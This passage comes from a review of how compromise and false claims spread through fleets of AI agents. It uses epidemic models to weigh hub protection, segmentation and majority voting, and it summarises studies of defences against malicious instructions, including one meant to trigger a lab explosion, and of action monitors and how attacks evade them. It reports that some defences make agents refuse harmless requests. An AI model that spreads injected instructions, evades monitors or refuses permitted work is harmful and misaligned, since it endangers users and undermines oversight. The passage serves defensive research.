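| Exposure of hubs | Check what the best-connected agents and files receive | Content infectious enough to spread without hubs |

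These quantities multiply, so several modest cuts can lower the reproduction number as much as one drastic cut. In the earlier example of an office where files were cleaned slowly, the reproduction number was 3.0. If the office cuts the number of users per file, the rate at which agents read and adopt content, and the time a file stays contaminated by a third each, the reproduction number falls to 3.0 × (2/3)³, or 0.89. Making only one of these cuts would lower it to 2.0.

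Reducing agents' contacts helps only if they don't redirect the same effort to the contacts they have left. This means the rate per link has to be fixed, rather than a total divided among the links. A measure that lowers adoption may work only against some kinds of content, as with the short warning in *Mind Viruses*.

Recovery has to cover every place where harmful content could survive. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that deleting a harmful email leaves the copies in agents' memories, and that replacing the model leaves a malicious plug-in in place. Restoring a backup can bring the content back.

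Someone also has to know that a resource needs cleaning. *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks* (Sharma, Uttam and Kumar, 2026) describes a telecoms supplier that restricts one of its tools after noticing faulty recommendations. Another supplier's agents keep using the tool because nobody tells them. The three Ericsson researchers propose a standard alert that would reach other suppliers almost immediately, instead of leaving them to notice poor service hours later. The alert would not shorten the time the first supplier takes to notice the fault.

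### Protecting hubs

The earlier hub network shows how much it matters which agents an organisation protects. In that network, 95% of agents have 4 contacts and 5% are hubs with 44. Suppose a protected agent neither catches the harmful content nor passes it on.

If the organisation protects a share *f* of agents at random, that share of links leads to a protected agent, and the reproduction number falls to (1 − *f*) times its original value. At a transmission probability of 0.1, the original value is 1.77. To bring it below 1 and prevent large outbreaks, the organisation must protect more than 1 − 1/1.77, or 43%, of its agents.

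Protecting hubs is much more efficient. Of the original 1.77, infected hubs account for 1.58 and ordinary agents for 0.19. Protecting a share *h* of the hubs leaves

0.19 + 1.58(1 − *h*)

which is below one once *h* exceeds 49%. Since hubs are only 5% of agents, this means protecting about 2.4% of the fleet.

| Transmission probability | Share of agents to protect at random | Share to protect, hubs first |
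|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 43% | 2.4% |
| 0.3 | 81% | 4.5% |
| 0.6 | 91% | 17% |

In the last row, the content is infectious enough to spread among ordinary agents even when every hub is protected, so the organisation must also protect about 12% of the ordinary agents.

If the organisation can protect only 5% of its agents, protecting the hubs works much better than protecting agents at random. At a transmission probability of 0.1, protecting a random 5% reduces the reach of a large outbreak from 17% of the fleet to 14%. Protecting all the hubs prevents large outbreaks, and an outbreak that starts with an ordinary agent then reaches an average of 1.3 agents.

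Imperfect protection can be enough. Filtering out half of the transmissions coming into every hub lowers the reproduction number as much as fully protecting half of the hubs. That would be just enough at a transmission probability of 0.1, but at 0.3 the filters would have to stop 91% of incoming transmissions.

An organisation that doesn't know which agents are hubs could pick links at random from its logs and protect the agent at one end of each. A hub has eleven times as many links as an ordinary agent, so this method finds hubs without a complete map. At a transmission probability of 0.1, the organisation would have to protect about 8% of its agents this way, compared with 43% if it picked agents at random.

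Shared resources can be hubs too. In the earlier variation on the office with slow cleaning, a tenth of the resources had 110 users each and the rest had 10. The reproduction number was 3.9 if recovered agents were immune. Keeping a random tenth of the resources free of contamination would lower it to 3.5, but protecting the most widely used tenth instead would lower it to about 0.25. Those popular resources account for 55% of all links between agents and resources, so having a person approve every change to them could delay more than half of what the office's agents write.

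### Dividing a fleet into parts

Segmentation means dividing a fleet into parts that can't infect one another. Nagaraj and Lee simulated it with 4,000 agents on a purely random network with a reproduction number of 2, where a large outbreak reaches 80% of an undivided fleet. When the fleet was divided into *m* equal parts, the worst outbreak from one infected agent reached 80%/*m* of the fleet.

A large outbreak infects the same share of the affected part as it would of an undivided fleet. Nagaraj and Lee assume that agents in a divided fleet have as many contacts as before, all inside their own part, so each infected agent still infects two others on average at first. The final-size equation, *S* = 1 − e^(−2*S*), doesn't contain the number of agents, so a large outbreak reaches 80% of agents in both a part of 250 and a fleet of 4,000. The chance that one infected agent starts a large outbreak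 also stays at about 80%.

That assumption matters because if the organisation cut the links between four parts and agents didn't replace them, each agent would lose about three-quarters of its contacts. The reproduction number would fall from 2 to 0.5, and large outbreaks would become impossible. A real division probably lies between these cases, because agents that can no longer ask a colleague in another department may ask one in their own.

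The benefit shrinks if several agents are infected at the start, because they may be in different parts. The last column of this table gives the average share of the fleet that ends up infected when an attacker starts by infecting 16 agents at random.

| Number of parts | Worst outbreak from one infected agent | Average reach from 16 infected agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 40% | 80% |
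| 4 | 20% | 77% |
| 8 | 10% | 65% |
| 16 | 5% | 44% |

An attacker who can choose the targets can infect more of the fleet. An outbreak that starts with one infected agent in each of the 16 parts would reach about 64% of the fleet on average, and starting with several in each part would bring the total close to 80%. Nagaraj and Lee therefore regard segmentation as protection against accidents that start in one place or attackers with few ways in. It would not stop a faulty document that every part downloads on the same morning.

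### Messages that cross the division

Segmentation also fails if it covers only some of the routes between agents. In Nagaraj and Lee's earlier two-route example, a large outbreak reaches 31% of the fleet when each compromised agent infects, on average, 0.8 others through technical links and 0.4 through persuasion.

Suppose the organisation divides the technical links into isolated parts but lets agents message anyone. Each compromised agent still affects as many others as before, although infections through technical links now stay within its own part. If the parts are large, the outbreak reaches 31% of the whole fleet, the same share as without the division.

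Nagaraj and Lee prove a related result for cases where each compromised agent persuades more than one other on average. A large outbreak then reaches at least the share of the fleet that persuasion alone would reach, however many parts there are. If each compromised agent persuades 1.2 others on average, that minimum is 31%.

Much weaker persuasion can also spread an outbreak between parts when the infection already spreads by the technical route inside each part. In the fleet of 4,000 agents divided into 16 parts, with a technical reproduction number of 2, a large outbreak in one part infects about 200 agents. If each has a 1% chance of persuading one agent somewhere in the fleet, the outbreak infects about 1.9 agents in other parts. Each of those has an 80% chance of starting another large outbreak, so one part's outbreak starts about 1.5 others at first. To prevent the outbreak from moving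 through the fleet this way, the organisation would have to keep persuasion below about one success for every 150 infected agents.

These calculations assume that a persuaded agent can also pass on the technical compromise. Nagaraj and Lee think this is usually true in a shared workspace, because the harmful action is often writing something that other agents read.

Measures against persuasion differ from those against technical spread. Nagaraj and Lee suggest labeling each piece of text with its source, so that an agent can tell its user's instructions from a colleague's message. They also suggest that a request from another agent should never carry the user's permissions, and that agents should only be able to message those they need to. A company may have to coordinate several departments to do this, since the people who manage passwords and network access often don't decide how agents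 treat messages.

Running different models in different parts of a network may help less against persuasion than against technical attacks. An attack written for one program often fails on another, but a convincing false story might work on many models. Nagaraj and Lee call this difference plausible but say it still needs testing.

### Enough links to check, few enough to contain

Cutting links can limit the spread of errors, but it can also make it harder for agents to catch one another's mistakes. Niu and colleagues combined the two effects in one model and asked whether a network can have enough links for agents to check one another but few enough to stop errors from multiplying.

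Agents check answers by majority vote. Each agent starts with its own answer to a question, receives one from each neighbour, and goes with the majority. All the answers are independent and equally likely to be right. In the main example, there are 32 agents, each answer has a 65% chance of being right, and the target for the majority is 90%. With 14 links, an agent has 15 answers, including its own, and the majority is right 88.7% of the time. With 16 links and 17 answers, this rises to 90.1%, so every agent needs at least 16 links to meet the target.

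For the contagion half, an agent that receives a false claim either adopts it and starts repeating it or rejects it. An agent that has adopted the claim repeats it until someone corrects it. It can adopt the claim again later if it loses the correction, for example when its memory fills up. The example assumes that an infected agent exposes each neighbour 0.12 times on average before correction. If an exposed agent adopts the claim with probability *q* and everyone has *d* links, the reproduction number is

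*R* = 0.12*qd*

When agents have different numbers of links, the largest eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix replaces *d*. This eigenvalue is at least the average number of links, which is at least the least connected agent's number. If every agent has at least 16 links, *R* is therefore at least 0.12 × 16 × *q*. Niu and colleagues' theorem follows directly. If this minimum *R* is one or more, no network can meet both requirements. If it is below one, giving every agent exactly 16 links meets both and produces the lowest possible *R*. Extra links for a few hubs would raise *R* without making the least connected agents more accurate.

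| Chance that an exposed agent adopts the claim | *R* with 16 links each | *R* with 30 links each | Numbers of links that meet both requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in six | 0.32 | 0.60 | 16 to 31 |
| One in three | 0.64 | 1.20 | 16 to 24 |
| Two in three | 1.28 | 2.40 | None |

Lowering adoption therefore reduces spread and leaves room for more checking. In this example, the two requirements conflict only if exposed agents adopt the claim more than about 52% of the time.

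### What the simulated outbreaks add

The 21,000 simulated outbreaks described earlier test only the contagion half of the model. When exposed agents adopted the claim a third of the time, increasing the links per agent from 16 to 30 raised the share of outbreaks that reached at least seven agents from 4.6% to 19.6%. When they adopted it two-thirds of the time, a rate at which no number of links met both requirements, the share was already 26.6% with 16 links.

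By the checking formula, going from 16 to 30 links would raise accuracy from 90% to about 96%. At the lower adoption rate, the extra links would also make a false claim about four times as likely to reach seven agents. Whether the added accuracy is worth that risk depends on how often false claims arise and how much harm they do.

The conflict changes if a sender has a fixed number of exposures to divide among its neighbours. Niu and colleagues repeated the simulations with a total of 1.8 exposures per infected agent. *R* is then 1.8*q* regardless of the number of links, which gives 0.3, 0.6 and 1.2 at the three adoption rates. Agents could all be linked to one another at the two lower rates without pushing *R* above one. At the highest rate, removing links can't bring *R* below one, so the organisation would have to lower adoption or correct errors faster.

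The simulations didn't include voting. Niu and colleagues calculated accuracy separately, so no simulated agent used its neighbours' answers to reject a false claim. Every agent in a given network also had the same number of links, so the runs can't show how hubs would affect an outbreak.

The model also assumes that links carry votes much more reliably than false claims. In the checking half, every neighbour's vote arrives, but in the contagion half, an infected agent exposes each neighbour only 0.12 times on average. If false claims travelled as reliably as votes, *R* with 16 links would be 16*q*, and it would stay below one only if exposed agents adopted fewer than about 6% of false claims. The comfortable range of 16 to 24 links therefore depends on this difference in reliability.

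### The experiment with six agents

In the earlier experiment with six copies of grok-4.3, agents accepted a false report only if its stated reliability exceeded that of their own information. The first agent therefore directly misled more of the others when it had more contacts.

For 12 of the 36 questions, the researchers also followed the claim until it stopped spreading. It reached an average of 1.0 of the five other agents when each agent had two contacts, and 1.67 when each had four or five. An average of 1.67 agents had information that scored lower than the report, so four contacts were already enough for the claim to reach every agent that would accept it. With two contacts per agent, the network was a ring, and an agent with better information could block the claim's path.

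The experiment shows that extra links can expose more agents to an error, but it didn't measure whether they also help agents correct one. Niu and colleagues acknowledge that it therefore isn't evidence that a medium number of links works best. The experiment also tested only one small family of networks, so it can't show how larger ones behave.

### Why independent errors are the weak assumption

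In the model, majority voting is accurate because the agents make different mistakes. But in the earlier tests of small open models, errors had a correlation of 0.40 even between different models.

A simple extension shows what this does to the target of 90%. Suppose that with probability *c* all agents give the same answer, which is right 65% of the time, and that otherwise they answer independently. The correlation between any two agents' errors is then *c*. If *B* is the accuracy of an independent majority, overall accuracy is

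0.65*c* + (1 − *c*)*B*

| Correlation between errors | Links needed per agent for 90% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 16 |
| 0.1 | 22 |
| 0.2 | More than the 31 available |
| 0.4 | No number is enough |

If the correlation between agents' errors is 0.4, even an unlimited number of agents would be right only 86% of the time. Adding links would then raise the risk of contagion without ever achieving the target accuracy. Real errors may not follow this all-or-nothing pattern, and a correlation measured on one set of questions may not apply to another. But even a small correlation can remove most of the safe range. At 0.1, agents need 22 links to reach the target, and with an adoption rate of one in three they can safely have at most 24.

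The independence assumption is especially doubtful in a model of contagion, because agents that repeat one another's claims no longer answer independently. Ten agents that copied the same false note would give ten wrong votes. Independence is more realistic if agents record their answers before they see anyone else's, but agents that run on the same model or read the same faulty source can still share a mistake.

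### The loss of cooperation

Defences can also make agents less useful to one another. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski et al., 2025) measured this in a simulated chemistry laboratory run by seven agents with different roles. After the agents had begun their normal work, the researchers sent one of them a malicious instruction intended to cause an explosion, then recorded whether the agents eventually had the laboratory robot carry it out.

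The researchers tested four defences: passive and active safety instructions, and passive and active "vaccines", which are false memories of having safely handled a different malicious request. The passive versions taught agents to be wary or to refuse, and the active versions also taught them to stop harmful instructions from spreading, for example by warning others.

| Defence | Runs without an explosion |
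|---|---|
| None | 76.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% |

Each percentage covers 180 runs on five OpenAI models. The results with no defence and with the active vaccine differed by 24 runs, which is unlikely to be chance. The active vaccine and the active instructions differed by only 4 runs, so the study gives little reason to prefer either. Results also varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. On GPT-4o mini, half of the runs ended in an explosion with or without the passive vaccine, while the active vaccine raised the share of safe runs from 50% to 86%.

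To measure cooperation, Peigné and colleagues gave agents harmless but unusual instructions and counted how often they complied. Across 5,400 trials, the defences tended to make agents less willing to comply, and with some models the safest agents were also the most suspicious. The test did not measure how refusals affected a team's work. A team might still finish after refusing some odd requests, or one refusal might hold up everyone else. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may be better at telling an odd request from a dangerous one.

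Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, measured how defences affected the work agents completed. Their agents worked on separate faults in the same codebase, and in some runs one agent was compromised. One defence used a second model to summarise what tools returned, so that the working agent never saw the original text. The summaries lost useful detail, and the share of faults fixed fell by 9.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.0). This reduction occurred whether or not there was an attack.

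Another defence, a monitor that checked every action, cut the compromised agent's success rate from 72% to 12%, but wrongly blocked at least one action in 28% of harmless tasks. The agents usually tried again, so the number of tasks they completed didn't measurably change. Judging the monitor's effect on harmless tasks therefore requires counting both false alarms and completed tasks. Making the monitor more lenient eliminated the false alarms but raised the attack success rate to 30%. The attacks followed fixed templates, so the monitor might do worse against an attacker who adapted to it.

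In tests of single agents, how much a defence reduced performance depended on its design. *AgentSys* (2026) found that two strict forms of isolation, IsolateGPT and CaMeL, stopped every attack but more than halved the agent's success at ordinary tasks. In *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026), a stricter policy reduced success at harmless tasks only from 94.8% to 92.1%. *ATrust* (2026) adjusted what the agent could trust to suit each task. This kept attack success below 5%, and in eight of ten settings the agent under attack did better at its tasks with the defence than without it. Each paper also proposes its own defence, which gives its authors a reason to choose comparisons that favour it.

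If a defence lowers task completion by a similar amount for every agent that uses it, protecting only the hubs lowers the fleet's average much less than protecting agents at random. Suppose full protection lowers an agent's task completion by 9.2 points, as the summaries did. In the hub network at a transmission probability of 0.1, protecting 43% of agents at random would lower the fleet's average by 4.0 points, while protecting half the hubs would lower it by 0.2. The loss from protecting hubs could be larger, because other agents may depend on their work. The summaries also gave far less than full protection, since the compromised agent still succeeded 48% of the time.
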